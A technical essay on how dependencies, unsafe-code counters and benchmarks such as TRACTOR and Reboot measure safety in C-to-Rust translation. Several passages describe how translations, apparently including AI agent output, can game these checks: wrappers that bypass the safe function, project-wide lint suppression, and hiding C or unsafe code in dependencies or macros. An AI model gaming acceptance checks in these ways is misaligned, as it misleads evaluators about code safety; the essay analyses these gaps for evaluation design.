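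The author of `logpack` can switch to the C library by changing one line of the manifest:

```toml
flate2 = { version = "1.1.9", default-features = false, features = ["zlib"] }
```

The tree then looks like this, leaving out the dependencies of the crates at the ends:

```text
logpack
└── flate2
    ├── crc32fast
    └── libz-sys
        [build-dependencies]
        ├── cc
        ├── pkg-config
        └── vcpkg
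```

The Rust source of `logpack` doesn't change and still calls safe functions such as `ZlibEncoder::new`. The unsafe code is inside flate2, as Firefox's copy of the source on the code browser Searchfox shows. The safe method `compress` converts two Rust arrays to raw pointers and lengths and passes those to zlib's C function `deflate`. The C code also calls back into Rust, because flate2 gives zlib two Rust functions for allocating and freeing memory.

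The tree doesn't reveal whether Cargo will compile any C source. That depends on the build script in Docs.rs' *libz-sys 1.1.29*, which makes different choices on different machines. With the ordinary `zlib` feature, it works as follows:

- On Android, Haiku and OpenHarmony it links the system's copy of zlib.
- On Windows it first looks for a copy installed through vcpkg, a package manager for C and C++ libraries. If it finds none, it compiles the C source that comes with the package.
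- On Linux and most other systems it tries to compile and link a tiny C program against the system's zlib. If this works, it links that copy. Otherwise it compiles the bundled source.

The bundled source has 15 C files, or 11 when the target is WebAssembly. A developer can force the script to compile them on Linux by enabling the package's `static` feature or setting the environment variable `LIBZ_SYS_STATIC` to 1. Setting the variable to 0 overrides the feature. A developer's laptop might therefore link the system's zlib while a minimal build server compiles the bundled copy, even with the same source and `Cargo.lock`. The lock file records the version of `libz-sys`, but not which copy of zlib the program will use.

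### When another dependency turns C on

A project can keep flate2's default settings and still get the C backend if another crate in its dependency graph requests it. Cargo normally compiles a given version of a package once, with every feature that any crate in the graph has requested, a behavior called feature unification. This works well as long as features only add functions, but a flate2 feature can replace the library that existing functions use.

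Suppose version 2 of `table`, the crate that formats reports for `logpack`, starts compressing its reports with zlib:

```toml
# logpack/Cargo.toml
[dependencies]
flate2 = "1.1.9"
table = "2"

# table/Cargo.toml
[dependencies]
flate2 = { version = "1.1.9", features = ["zlib"] }
```

`logpack` has requested the default backend and `table` has requested zlib as well, so Cargo compiles flate2 with both features. The tree now contains both libraries:

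```text
logpack
├── flate2
│   ├── crc32fast
│   ├── libz-sys
│   └── miniz_oxide
└── table
    └── flate2 (*)
```

The asterisk marks a package already listed in the tree. When both backends are available, flate2 uses zlib, so `logpack` now runs C whenever it compresses a file, even though neither its source nor its request for flate2 has changed. Setting `default-features = false` in `logpack`'s manifest wouldn't help, because this only withdraws `logpack`'s own request for the default features. A manifest can't remove a feature that another crate has requested.

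Cargo doesn't unify features across incompatible versions of a package, so a crate that used a future flate2 2.0 wouldn't affect one that used 1.1.9. Under Cargo's current rules, features that only a build script needs don't affect the copy in the finished program either. But Cargo allows only one package per `links` value, which leaves less room for separate copies of a `-sys` crate. If any crate in the graph turns on the `static` feature of `libz-sys`, it does so for every crate that uses zlib. According to a comment in the `libz-sys` build script, the environment variable exists partly so that the person building the program can overrule such a crate.

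The Rust implementation of Git, gix, had let users choose among several zlib libraries. In 2025 its developers decided to use zlib-rs by default, and they also wanted to stop compiling miniz_oxide. According to a commit message on GitHub, miniz_oxide stayed in the build because one of gix's packages depended on `zip`, which turned on flate2's `rust_backend` feature. Unification kept an unneeded safe library in this build, and it would have kept a C library in the same way.

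In *Default to zlib-rs and drop other options*, the proposal for that change, joshtriplett explains that the choice had been awkward because users might want the system's zlib or need the C code in their program to use a particular version. gix therefore advised other libraries to leave certain features off, and advised developers of finished programs to turn them on for speed. This arrangement depends on every library in the dependency graph following the advice.

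If both the `zlib` and `zlib-rs` features are enabled, flate2 uses zlib-rs, but `libz-sys` stays in the dependency graph and its build script still runs. The program then depends on a C compression library that flate2 never calls. A reviewer who reads only the dependency tree might conclude that flate2 compresses data in C. According to Lib.rs, the order of preference among the backends may change at any time.

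The default may also change. According to the same page, `rust_backend` may switch to zlib-rs, and *zlib-rs* (de Vries, 2026) reports that zlib-rs is on track to become flate2's default. A routine update could then replace a compression library written in safe Rust with a faster one that contains some unsafe code. The update would introduce no C, and projects that rely on the default wouldn't have to edit their manifests.

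### SQLite through a single feature

The amount of C behind a feature can be far larger than zlib. `rusqlite` is a Rust interface to SQLite, a database engine written in C. Many programs include it like this:

```toml
rusqlite = { version = "0.37", features = ["bundled"] }
```

`rusqlite` passes the feature on to `libsqlite3-sys`, whose build script compiles `sqlite3.c`, a single file that contains the whole engine. SQLite's developers counted about 156,000 lines of C, excluding blank lines and comments, in version 3.42, released in 2023. Enabling the feature in a manifest can therefore add more C to a build than Arvinte and Cornelius's tool removed by translating the libgit2 program.

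If the original C program already used SQLite, calling it through `rusqlite` leaves that part unchanged and puts a safe interface in front of it. If the original instead had 2,000 lines of its own storage code and the model replaced them with SQLite, the translated program might well be more reliable, since SQLite's developers test it unusually thoroughly, but it would contain many times more C than the original.

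Without the `bundled` feature, `libsqlite3-sys` looks for SQLite on the machine. The operating system then supplies the same C engine and can deliver security fixes without a new build. With `bundled`, the project controls the exact version and has to update it. A rule against `bundled` features would therefore change who provides the C, but the program would still depend on it.

Package authors use various names for such features. `libz-sys` has `static`, while the `openssl` crate has `vendored`, which compiles OpenSSL from source. OpenSSL's C files are in a third package, `openssl-src`, so a reviewer who opened only `openssl` and `openssl-sys` wouldn't find them. The name `vendored` can also be confusing, because Rust programmers use "vendoring" to mean copying the source of all a project's dependencies into the project. A project can use the `vendored` feature without copying its dependencies,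 and vice versa.

### Package names that mislead

The `-sys` suffix is a convention that Cargo doesn't enforce, and some packages with the suffix contain no C. For example, `linux-raw-sys` consists of Rust types and constants that bindgen generated from the Linux kernel's header files, and it links no library. The `rustix` crate uses these definitions to make system calls without going through the C library.

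`libz-rs-sys` has no C inside either. De Vries describes it as a C-compatible interface to zlib-rs, which developers can compile into a replacement for the C library. It is mainly meant to let C programs call Rust, but for a time Rust crates used it too. In Firefox's copy of flate2, the file for C backends can call `libz-rs-sys` through the same raw pointers that it uses for zlib. Those calls are unsafe and look like calls to C functions, although the code that runs is Rust. Newer versions of flate2 call zlib-rs directly.

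A package without the `-sys` suffix can also compile C. `ring`, the cryptographic library with the prebuilt Windows files, has a build script that compiles C and assembly derived from BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL. Programs often get `ring` indirectly, through a crate for encrypted network connections. A rule that rejected every package ending in `-sys` would reject `linux-raw-sys` and accept `ring`. Checking for the `links` key would detect `ring` but miss any package that runs `gcc` itself and leaves the key out.

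### C translated into unsafe Rust

A dependency can also behave much like C when the build compiles only Rust. Rust developer David Tolnay created `unsafe-libyaml` from libyaml, a C library that reads and writes the YAML data format. He used C2Rust, a tool that translates C mechanically. The translation keeps the structure of the original, so a C pointer becomes a raw pointer in Rust, and code that moves a pointer through a block of memory still does so. The Rust compiler can't check those operations any better than a C compiler could, and a faithful translation would preserve any memory errors in the original C.

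Most programmers use `unsafe-libyaml` through `serde_yaml`, a widely used crate that converts between YAML and Rust data structures. Its interface is safe, so a program that forbids unsafe code in its own source can still read a configuration file with one function call. The build doesn't run a C compiler or link a YAML library installed on the machine. Tolnay stopped maintaining `serde_yaml` in 2024, but existing programs still depend on it.

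Searchfox's *miniz_oxide* describes the `miniz_oxide` crate, a Rust port of the C library miniz, as "fully safe". The crate implements the same compression methods in Rust code that the compiler can check. Both `miniz_oxide` and `unsafe-libyaml` would pass a test for the absence of C, but `unsafe-libyaml` still relies on the kind of pointer handling that people translate C to Rust to eliminate.

A translating model could produce a package like `unsafe-libyaml` by running C2Rust on the parts of a program it had failed to translate into safe Rust. A check that bans C and assembly in dependencies would accept the package.

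## What do counts of unsafe code in dependencies measure?

A ban on C in dependencies doesn't distinguish `miniz_oxide` from `unsafe-libyaml`, but a count of unsafe code does. The widely used Cargo plugin cargo-geiger counts the unsafe Rust in a crate and in each of its dependencies. Its developers compare unsafe code to radiation, which people can't always avoid but should contain.

### How cargo-geiger arrives at its numbers

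The tool reads source files with syn, a library that turns Rust text into a syntax tree. It counts unsafe functions, unsafe methods (functions attached to a type), expressions in unsafe code, unsafe traits, and implementations of unsafe traits. An expression is a piece of code that produces a value, such as a call or an addition, so one line often contains several.

According to its changelog, cargo-geiger's counting library counts every expression inside an unsafe function as unsafe, including ordinary arithmetic. The library also treats any function with the attribute `no_mangle` or `export_name` as unsafe, and both attributes also trigger the `unsafe_code` lint.

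A package usually contains files that a particular build doesn't need, such as Windows code in a Linux build. The compiler writes `.d` files that list the source files it has read. Since version 0.3.0, cargo-geiger has used these lists to print every count as two numbers, x/y, where x is the count for files that the compiler read and y is the count for the whole package. The first number therefore includes unsafe code in functions that the program never calls. By default, cargo-geiger leaves out tests, which it recognizes by their attributes.

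The documentation includes a report that the developers made by running the tool on itself. This is the row for `anyhow`, a library for handling errors, with the column headings above it:

```text
Functions  Expressions  Impls  Traits  Methods  Dependency
15/18      432/439      3/3    0/0     11/11    ☢️ anyhow 1.0.40
```

`anyhow` has 18 unsafe functions, 15 of them in files that this build used. Those files also contain 432 of the crate's 439 unsafe expressions, all three of its unsafe trait implementations, and all 11 unsafe methods. The crate declares no unsafe traits. The radiation symbol means that the build used at least some of the crate's unsafe code.

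A padlock marks a crate with no unsafe code in the files used and a `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` line, and a question mark means the line is missing. `miniz_oxide` has a padlock and zeros in every column. `backtrace`, which produces the list of function calls that led to an error, has a question mark and the entry 0/623 under expressions. The package contains 623 unsafe expressions, but none are in files this build used, probably because `backtrace` is an optional dependency that the developers had not enabled. If another crate enabled it, the first number would rise without any change to `backtrace`.

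The last line of the report gives totals for the whole build, including 20,550 unsafe expressions in the files used. Adding up the rows shows that the tool counts each package once, even if it appears many times in the tree. Half of the total comes from `openssl`, `git2` and `curl`, which are safe wrappers around C libraries. The three packages that link those libraries, `openssl-sys`, `libgit2-sys` and `curl-sys`, together contribute 167. Another 606 come from `core-foundation`, which wraps Apple's system libraries, so the total would be different on Linux, and the developers presumably ran the tool on a Mac.

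### What cargo-geiger misses

According to its developers, cargo-geiger misses unsafe code inside macros because it doesn't expand them, and it probably misses code that a build script generates. For the earlier example, in which `logpack` reads memory at address 16 through the macro `peek!`, it would report zeros and padlocks for both crates.

The report has no column for native code, which is the larger gap for translated C. `libz-sys` and `curl-sys` have zeros in every column and a question mark, which means "No `unsafe` usage found". Both packages exist to link C libraries, but the report doesn't count the C source because it isn't Rust, and declarations of C functions, as written before the 2024 edition, fall into none of the five categories. The report also omits the standard library, since Cargo doesn't treat it as a package that the project depends on.

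The roadmap in the same documentation once set the goal of detecting all unsafe code. The developers called this "probably too ambitious" and suggested scanning for `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` as a reliable alternative. That alternative also has a gap, because Cargo's lint cap keeps the line from being enforced in downloaded packages.

Development of cargo-geiger continues, but slowly. The package directory listed 33 releases by late 2025. Version 0.12.0 came 14 months after version 0.11.7, which was released in February 2024, and version 0.13.0 followed in August 2025. By late November 2025 the tool was downloaded about 5,900 times a month. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded 48 open issues in May 2025. Slow maintenance matters more for a counter than for many other tools, because a counter's parser has to keep up with changes in Rust's syntax.

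Cargo-geiger's developers have also become more careful about what its counts are for. In an early description, they called the project an attempt to put pressure on library authors to avoid unnecessary unsafe code, and they later added that it wasn't meant to discourage necessary uses. In the current description, they drop that aim and offer "statistical input to auditing". They state that the tool isn't meant to advise whether code is insecure, and ask people to report the results with care. An acceptance check that rejected any translation whose count exceeded a fixed limit would use the tool for a purpose its developers have ruled out.

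### Text search, syntax trees and the compiler

Some translators use a much simpler counter. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) presents RustPrint, whose language-model agents can call the `unsafe_detect` tool after each edit to see how much unsafe code remains. The tool searches every Rust file in the crate's folder for the word `unsafe` and reports the number of matches as the number of "unsafe block(s)".

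The search also matches comments and function declarations, and it counts a 400-line block the same as a one-line block. If an agent merged a file's ten small unsafe blocks into one large block, the count would fall from ten to one, although more code would be unsafe. The search also misses downloaded dependencies, because Cargo normally stores them outside the project's folder.

Counting from a syntax tree avoids the false matches in comments and gives a better idea of how much unsafe code there is. count-unsafe applies cargo-geiger's counting library to any folder without using Cargo, and counts both safe and unsafe code. In the source of Cargo 0.69.0, it found 238 unsafe expressions and 50,434 safe ones, so about 0.5 per cent were unsafe. A project that keeps copies of its dependencies could run the tool on that folder, but the count would include files that the build never uses.

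Only the compiler has the program after macro expansion, with the type of every value and the target of most calls. *Crustify* introduces a compiler-based tool, ffimap, partly because tools that parse unexpanded source miss the unsafe items that macros generate. ffimap counts the unsafe functions that a crate offers to its users and the safe functions with a raw pointer in their signature.

The second of these counts revealed a serious fault in `ffmpeg-next`, a community wrapper for ffmpeg. Its safe function `RateIter::new` accepts a raw pointer and returns an object that later dereferences it. A caller can pass any address without writing `unsafe`. A text search or a syntax count would have recorded the unsafe code that dereferences the pointer, but couldn't have shown that safe callers choose the address.

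A compiler can also help measure how much of a program leads to unsafe code. Paaßen and colleagues changed the Rust compiler to list every function containing unsafe code, then used the list to direct a fuzzer, which tests software with generated inputs. In their ten test programs, the fuzzer needed to monitor only about 20 per cent of the functions, on average, to follow the paths that lead to unsafe code.

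These tools take more effort to run because the code has to compile and each tool has to match the compiler version. The results cover only one platform and one set of features. The tools can identify calls into C, but they can't check the C code either.

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of tool. *ENCRUST* (2026) describes a translator that splits functions into a safe inner part and a wrapper that keeps the original raw-pointer signature, then tries to remove the wrappers. On Coreutils, a collection of command-line programs, it reduced unsafe lines by 46 per cent but unsafe calls by only 7 per cent, because each wrapper is itself an unsafe call site. A competing system, EvoC2Rust, produced fewer unsafe lines and calls, but none of its seven translated programs compiled.

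### An invented comparison of two translations

In this invented example, two models translate the same C program. Translation A has 40 unsafe expressions in its own code, and its dependencies contain no unsafe Rust or C. Translation B has no unsafe code of its own, but it uses a dependency with three unsafe expressions that call a C library of 150,000 lines, about the size of SQLite.

| Measure | Translation A | Translation B | Lower figure |
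|---|---:|---:|---|
| Unsafe expressions in own code | 40 | 0 | B |
| Unsafe expressions in the whole dependency graph | 40 | 3 | B |
| Lines of native code | 0 | 150,000 | A |

Counting unsafe code in B's whole dependency graph, instead of only in B's own code, doesn't change the ranking. B still appears to have less than a tenth as much unsafe code as A, because a call into C counts as a single expression no matter how much C code it runs. A ranks better than B only on the count of native lines.

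Combining the measures into one score requires a weight for C code, and none of the counters above provides a basis for choosing one. If each line of C counts as a fraction *w* of an unsafe expression, A scores 40 and B scores 3 + 150,000*w*. B has the lower score only if *w* is below 37/150,000, which means one unsafe expression counts for more than about 4,050 lines of C. A reasonable weight would differ between SQLite and 150,000 lines that a company wrote 20 years ago and never tested.

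B's developers could also improve its figures without making the program safer. If they linked to a copy of the library that was already installed on the machine, a tool that counted lines of C in the downloaded packages would find none. If they moved the three unsafe expressions into a macro, a syntax counter would find no unsafe code in the dependency graph. B would then score zero on all three measures while still running the same 150,000 lines of C.

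### How much published Rust uses unsafe code

A rule requiring a count of zero across the dependency graph would exclude a large part of crates.io. The most detailed survey is now old. In *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020) studied the registry as of September 2018 and managed to compile 15,097 of its 18,478 crates. They counted uses of the `unsafe` keyword, then used the compiler's internal form of each crate to trace which functions could reach unsafe code through calls. Where they couldn't tell which function a call would reach, they made one estimate assuming it was unsafe and another assuming it was safe. They treated the standard library as trusted.

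In one study, 29.4 per cent of crates used `unsafe` directly. When calls into dependencies are included, between 46 and 55 per cent had at least one function that might run unsafe code. The common statement that about half of Rust crates rely on unsafe code comes from this second figure.

The share of crates with unsafe code, either their own or in dependencies, rises from roughly half to 73 per cent if one counts all the code in dependencies rather than only the functions a crate calls. By this broader count, 38 per cent of crates had unsafe code only in their dependencies, 35 per cent used `unsafe` themselves, and 27 per cent had none in either place. These figures are approximate, since the paper elsewhere gives 29.4 per cent for crates that use `unsafe` themselves. The gap between half and 73 per cent matters when reading a report from cargo-geiger, because the tool counts files rather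 than calls and so includes unsafe code in dependencies even if the program never reaches that code.

Of the 473 most downloaded crates, 52.5 per cent used `unsafe` directly, a higher share than among other crates. Following the sensible advice to choose well-known dependencies is therefore likely to bring unsafe code into a translated crate. But more than 90 per cent of all crates had fewer than ten unsafe blocks.

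Evans and colleagues also found that in 84 per cent of the crates that declared `unsafe` functions, none of those functions performed an unsafe operation. The standard library function that sets a vector's length, for example, only changes a stored number, but if the number is too large, other code will read past the end of the vector's memory. cargo-geiger counts every expression in a function like this, so a crate whose author marks risky functions as `unsafe` can score worse than one whose author does not.

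The Rust Foundation, the non-profit organization that supports the language, published more recent figures in *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. In May 2024 crates.io had about 145,000 crates, of which about 127,000 contained significant code. Of the crates with significant code, 24,362, or 19.11 per cent, used the `unsafe` keyword, and 34.35 per cent called directly into another crate that used it.

The fall from 29 to 19 per cent doesn't show that Rust programmers had become more cautious, because the Foundation used a different tool and a sample more than eight times as large. A registry growing this fast gains many small packages, which may need little unsafe code. When Evans and colleagues rechecked the most downloaded crates after ten months, 82 per cent had the same number of unsafe blocks, 10 per cent had more and 8 per cent had fewer. The 34 per cent figure isn't comparable with the earlier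 figure of half either, because it covers only direct calls.

The two sources disagree about what the unsafe code is for. The Rust Foundation states that most uses of unsafe are calls into C, C++ and other foreign code, and that the crate with the most uses is a set of bindings for Windows, but it gives no percentage. Evans and colleagues found that only 22.5 per cent of calls to unsafe functions went to C, while 65 per cent went to unsafe functions written in Rust. Their evidence is better because they counted the calls, although the registry has changed a great deal since 2018. If their figures are still roughly right, banning C from dependencies would leave most unsafe calls in place.

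Research published in 2026 has concentrated on finding bugs in this code. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes a tool that scanned more than 100,000 crates in two days. It produced too many warnings to check, so the researchers examined a random sample of about 10,000 crates. They confirmed 114 bugs in 83 of them with Miri, an interpreter that runs Rust code and detects undefined behavior.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled crates had a confirmed bug, but a closer search finds many more bugs. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had language-model agents read 16 widely used crates and the C or C++ code underneath, and write programs to break them. The agents found 225 cases of undefined behavior. Each crate had at least three faults of some kind, and one had 61. The researchers chose these crates because they call foreign code, so the sample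 wasn't random. But translators are likely to use the same crates, which include the wrappers for OpenSSL, SQLite and libgit2.

### Does a higher count mean more vulnerabilities?

In *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2023) collected 433 vulnerabilities reported in Rust packages between 2014 and 2022. They examined 218 fixes for vulnerabilities and treated the lines that each fix removed as the vulnerable code. They then used a compiler plugin to determine which of these lines were in unsafe functions or blocks.

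Unsafe code was more common in vulnerable code than in the packages as a whole. The ratio of unsafe blocks averaged 0.261 in vulnerable code and 0.165 in the whole packages, and the ratio of unsafe functions averaged 0.059 and 0.034 respectively. Both differences were statistically significant, so a reviewer with limited time has good reason to read the unsafe parts of a package first.

Still, 95 per cent of the affected functions were safe functions. Zheng and colleagues report that 41.5 per cent of these contained an unsafe block, but they seem to have divided the 284 affected unsafe blocks by the 684 affected safe functions. One function can contain several blocks, so the true share may be lower. Either way, more than half of the affected functions contained no unsafe code.

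This is compatible with the finding that every memory-safety vulnerability involves unsafe code somewhere. About 36 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Zheng and colleagues could classify had nothing to do with memory or threads. A mistake in safe code can also make nearby unsafe code dangerous. If a programmer deleted the test for empty input from the earlier example `first_byte`, the fix would be to restore that test, which is safe code, so the count of unsafe code would not change.

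One very common vulnerability shows the same problem within unsafe code itself. A Rust type that implements the unsafe trait `Send` may move from one thread to another. Many library authors had made this promise for containers without considering what the containers might hold:

```rust
// Vulnerable: allows a Slot holding anything to change threads
unsafe impl<T> Send for Slot<T> {}

// Fixed: allows it only if the contents may change threads
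unsafe impl<T: Send> Send for Slot<T> {}
```

Both versions contain one unsafe implementation, so each would add one to the third column of cargo-geiger's report. Known vulnerabilities in the registry rose from 197 to 330 in July 2021. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to this mistake and a similar one with the trait `Sync`, which lets threads share a value.

That jump also raises a question about the link between unsafe code and vulnerabilities. In the preceding months, another group of researchers had reported 129 memory-safety faults from a single large search. People who look for memory errors in Rust concentrate on unsafe code, so they will find more vulnerabilities there. The true difference in vulnerabilities between safe and unsafe code may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

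Momeu and Sen give an example that a program's author could hardly detect from any count. The `ssh2` crate wraps a C library for secure remote connections. Its method `auth_methods` returns a piece of text listing the ways in which a user may log in, but that text sits in memory that the C library frees the next time the program calls the method. This code, in a program that forbids unsafe code, therefore reads freed memory:

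```rust
let methods = session.auth_methods("root")?;
session.auth_methods("root")?;
println!("{methods}");
```

The method's signature is at fault because it lets the caller keep the text for too long. A stricter signature would make the compiler reject the program without necessarily changing the number of unsafe expressions in the wrapper.

A comparison of two wrappers for libgit2 also shows that the amount of unsafe code reveals little about how safe a wrapper is. In the community wrapper, `git2`, 0.8 per cent of public functions are deliberately marked unsafe, against 1.6 per cent in the wrapper that *Crustify* generated. Ranking the two by these shares would favor `git2`, but Crustify's reviewing agents read 19 of its 64 source files and found 25 faults that let safe code cause undefined behavior. They had found six such faults in the generated wrapper and fixed them. The comparison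 is uneven because *Crustify* used its own system for both reviews and its wrapper may cover less of the library.

Native code further weakens the link between unsafe counts and vulnerabilities. The package with the most vulnerabilities in Zheng and colleagues' data, with 14, was `openssl-src`, which supplies OpenSSL's C source to other packages. That C code is the riskiest part of the package, but an unsafe count leaves it out because it isn't Rust. By contrast, `libc`, which declares the C library functions that much low-level Rust calls, had no reported vulnerabilities despite more than 100 million downloads. More people look for faults in widely used packages, which complicates such comparisons.

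Zheng and colleagues compared code within packages already known to be vulnerable. They didn't test whether a package with 400 unsafe expressions is more likely to have a vulnerability than one with 40, so their results don't support ranking dependencies by their counts. A count of zero rules out nearly all memory errors outside the trusted base if it covers the whole dependency graph, includes macro-generated code and comes with evidence that the build has no native code. It doesn't rule out other security flaws, such as access to the wrong file. Any other count mainly measures how much code a reviewer has to read.

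*Cargo Sherlock* (2025) presents a tool that combines several kinds of evidence about a crate. Each rule for trusting or distrusting a crate has a score, which is low if the tool's developers consider the rule dependable. The score is 5 for trusting a version that has passed an audit and for distrusting a crate with a critical security advisory. It is 30 for distrusting a crate because Miri has reported a problem, and between 60 and 100 for treating a crate as unsafe because it has many side effects. The developers therefore give a human audit far more weight than a count of side effects.

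## How do C-to-Rust translators and benchmarks treat dependencies?

A reader comparing two translators whose developers report no unsafe code needs to know what the developers counted as unsafe, which crates they examined, and whether the translated program could call third-party Rust or C. Developers usually explain the first but often omit the other two.

### What the TRACTOR benchmark counts

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the translators that other teams build for DARPA's TRACTOR programme. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's test projects and scoring method. By September 2026 the laboratory had released two batteries of small C projects and three larger projects, including a modified version of libgit2 with about 100,000 lines. The laboratory judges each translation on correctness, safety, performance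 and how natural the Rust is.

To measure safety, the laboratory uses a modified Rust compiler that reports every operation that needs unsafe code, such as dereferencing a raw pointer, calling an unsafe function or using inline assembly. The compiler ignores harmless code that happens to be inside an unsafe block. Take this function:

```rust
unsafe fn scaled(p: *const i32, k: i32) -> i32 {
    let factor = k * 2 + 1;
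    unsafe { *p * factor }
}
```

Only the dereference of `p` needs unsafe code here. cargo-geiger would also count the arithmetic in the first line, because that line is in an unsafe function. A translator can't lower the laboratory's figure by merging ten unsafe blocks into one, though that would lower a count from a text search for `unsafe`.

A call to a C function still counts as one operation, however much C code that function runs. Okhravi and colleagues don't say whether the count includes unsafe operations in dependencies. Either is possible, because Cargo can run a modified compiler on every crate in the build or only on the project's own packages. If the laboratory examines only the project's own packages, moving pointer code into a downloaded crate would lower a translation's count.

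The compiler can't determine whether an unsafe operation was necessary either, so the laboratory reports the raw numbers with a description of the unsafe code. How much is necessary depends largely on whether the test project is a program or a library. For a program, the laboratory supplies arguments, input and environment variables, then checks the output, error messages, return code and any changes to files. The translator may reorganize everything else, so the translated program rarely needs unsafe code. A translated library must keep the same function names and signatures so that existing C programs can load it in place of the original. It needs unsafe code to receive raw pointers from C, so comparing its count with a program's is unfair.

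### The wrapper that ignored its safe function

Programmers usually give a translated library a safe inner function that does the work and a thin unsafe wrapper that converts C's pointers to Rust types. Okhravi and colleagues found at least one team whose translation contained both, except that the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function. This invented version uses the earlier function `total`:

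```rust
pub fn total(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    a.iter().sum()
}

#[unsafe(export_name = "total")]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn total_for_c(a: *const i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut sum = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        sum += unsafe { *a.add(i as usize) };
    }
    sum
}
```

C programs that ask for `total` get `total_for_c`. The laboratory's tests call the library the same way, so it could get a perfect score without the safe function ever running. The unsafe count hardly helps, because it differs by only one. This wrapper contains two unsafe operations, one to move the pointer and one to dereference it, while a proper wrapper would contain only the call that turns a pointer and a length into a Rust array. According to Okhravi and colleagues, no automatic check can distinguish a wrapper that only converts types from one that also contains program logic.

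Some teams' translations also lowered their lint counts without improving the code. The laboratory measures how natural the Rust is partly by counting warnings from the compiler and from Clippy, and a programmer can silence a Clippy warning with an `allow` attribute. Sometimes there is a good reason to do so, as when a translation must reproduce the C program's exact value of pi and may have to ignore Clippy's recommendation to use Rust's own constant. But Okhravi and colleagues also saw attributes that silenced warnings across a whole project. The automatic score does not separate the two uses, and Okhravi and colleagues acknowledge that a translator can game it. Human reviewers take the attributes into account.

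One of the lints the laboratory uses reports public unsafe functions with no explanation of how to call them safely, so a project-wide `allow` can hide missing comments where a reviewer most needs them. The `allow` shouldn't change the count of unsafe operations, which doesn't come from a lint. Moving code into a downloaded crate would also remove its Clippy warnings, since Clippy normally checks only the project's own packages.

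### Which libraries a TRACTOR translation may use

Okhravi and colleagues assume that translations will use some third-party crates, but they don't give a rule for them. In their notes on the first battery, they say that a translator has three ways to handle a call to the C standard library: keep calling the C function, replace it with a Rust library, or translate it. In their guide for human reviewers, they approve of `thiserror`, a crate for defining error types, and `bitflags`, a crate for sets of on-off options. Reviewers mark a project down for unused dependencies. The guide has no criterion for how much unsafe or native code a dependency contains.

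This gap matters because popular crates already do much of what the test projects do. The second battery includes a JSON parser, image decoders, and code that decompresses DEFLATE data, which a translator could replace with one call to `flate2`. For the libgit2 project, a translation built on the wrapper `git2` would run much of the C code it was supposed to replace, while one built on `gix` would run a separate Rust implementation. If the unsafe count left out dependencies, both translations might get the same score. The laboratory changed libgit2 heavily for the benchmark, so a translator couldn't swap in either crate without some adjustment.

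Suppose a translator went further and put a test program's original C into a new crate, with a build script to compile it and a safe wrapper around it. The translated program would need only a few lines of Rust. It would pass every functional test, because the laboratory uses the compiled C as the standard of correct behavior. It would run about as fast as the original, trigger hardly any Clippy warnings, and have no unsafe operations outside the new crate.

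A human reviewer would probably notice if a translation moved unsafe code or C into its dependencies. The laboratory advises reviewers to read the C first and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it before they score the result. But people can't read each of the thousands of translations in a training process, and the automatic measures would rank such a translation near the top. Okhravi and colleagues report no team that has moved code this way.

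### What Reboot's zero covers

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* describes Reboot, a system developed by researchers at Amazon and the National University of Singapore. They set a stricter rule, allowing no unsafe blocks in their own translations. Reboot's language-model agents first remove features from a C interpreter, one or a few at a time, until it can do little more than print text. They translate that version and then restore the features in Rust. One agent translates, another runs the tests and looks for cheating, and a third reviews the code and rejects unsafe blocks. A manager agent directs them and refers difficult questions to a human user.

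The researchers tried Reboot on six interpreters. All the translations passed every test that the agents could see, but they did less well on tests that the researchers had kept back:

| Program | Language that it runs | Lines of C | Lines of Rust | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| awk | AWK | 6,332 | 9,514 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | bc, a calculator language | 7,525 | 6,784 | 79% |
| picoc | part of C | 8,486 | 14,259 | 70% |
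| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 12,191 | 92% |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 16,235 | 75% |
| pocketpy | part of Python | 23,271 | 24,348 | 62% |

The researchers report zero unsafe blocks for each program but don't list the crates it uses. The Rust versions aren't much shorter than the C, which suggests that the agents didn't hand most of the work to an existing interpreter. The mujs translation also contains about 1,500 lines for regular expressions, which a well-known crate could have handled. The researchers chose C programs without complex external dependencies, so the agents had few libraries to replace. But line counts are little evidence about how the agents handled small tasks such as system calls, which may need only a few lines of unsafe code.

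Those tasks caused trouble in picoc, whose scripts can call Unix functions. Late in the translation, the reviewing agent found 83 unsafe blocks. The translating agent replied that calls to the operating system inherently need unsafe code. The user, one of the researchers, rejected this, told the system to remove every unsafe block, and suggested widely used third-party crates for the Unix functions. The researchers' summary of the message lists `nix` and `libc`.

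These two crates do different jobs. `libc` declares the functions of the C library, and a program needs an unsafe block to call nearly all of them. `nix` puts safe functions around many of the same calls. Here are two ways to ask for the number of the current process:

```rust
// An unsafe block in the translation
fn process_id_a() -> i32 {
    unsafe { libc::getpid() }
}

// An unsafe block in nix
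fn process_id_b() -> i32 {
    nix::unistd::getpid().as_raw()
}
```

Both functions call the same C function and return the same number. Under Reboot's rule, the reviewing agent would reject `process_id_a` and accept `process_id_b`.

When the agents tried again, they reduced the unsafe blocks to four and put these inside safe wrappers. The user rejected the wrappers too, for a reason the researchers summarize as "encapsulation != elimination". Two of the remaining problems were `fork`, which duplicates a running process, and `ftruncate`, which changes a file's length. The user told the agents to make both report an error instead of working. Using `nix` wouldn't have solved the problem with `fork`, because the `nix` version is also an unsafe function. Some code reinterpreted an integer as one of a fixed set of options, and the agents had to replace it with code that checked the integer first.

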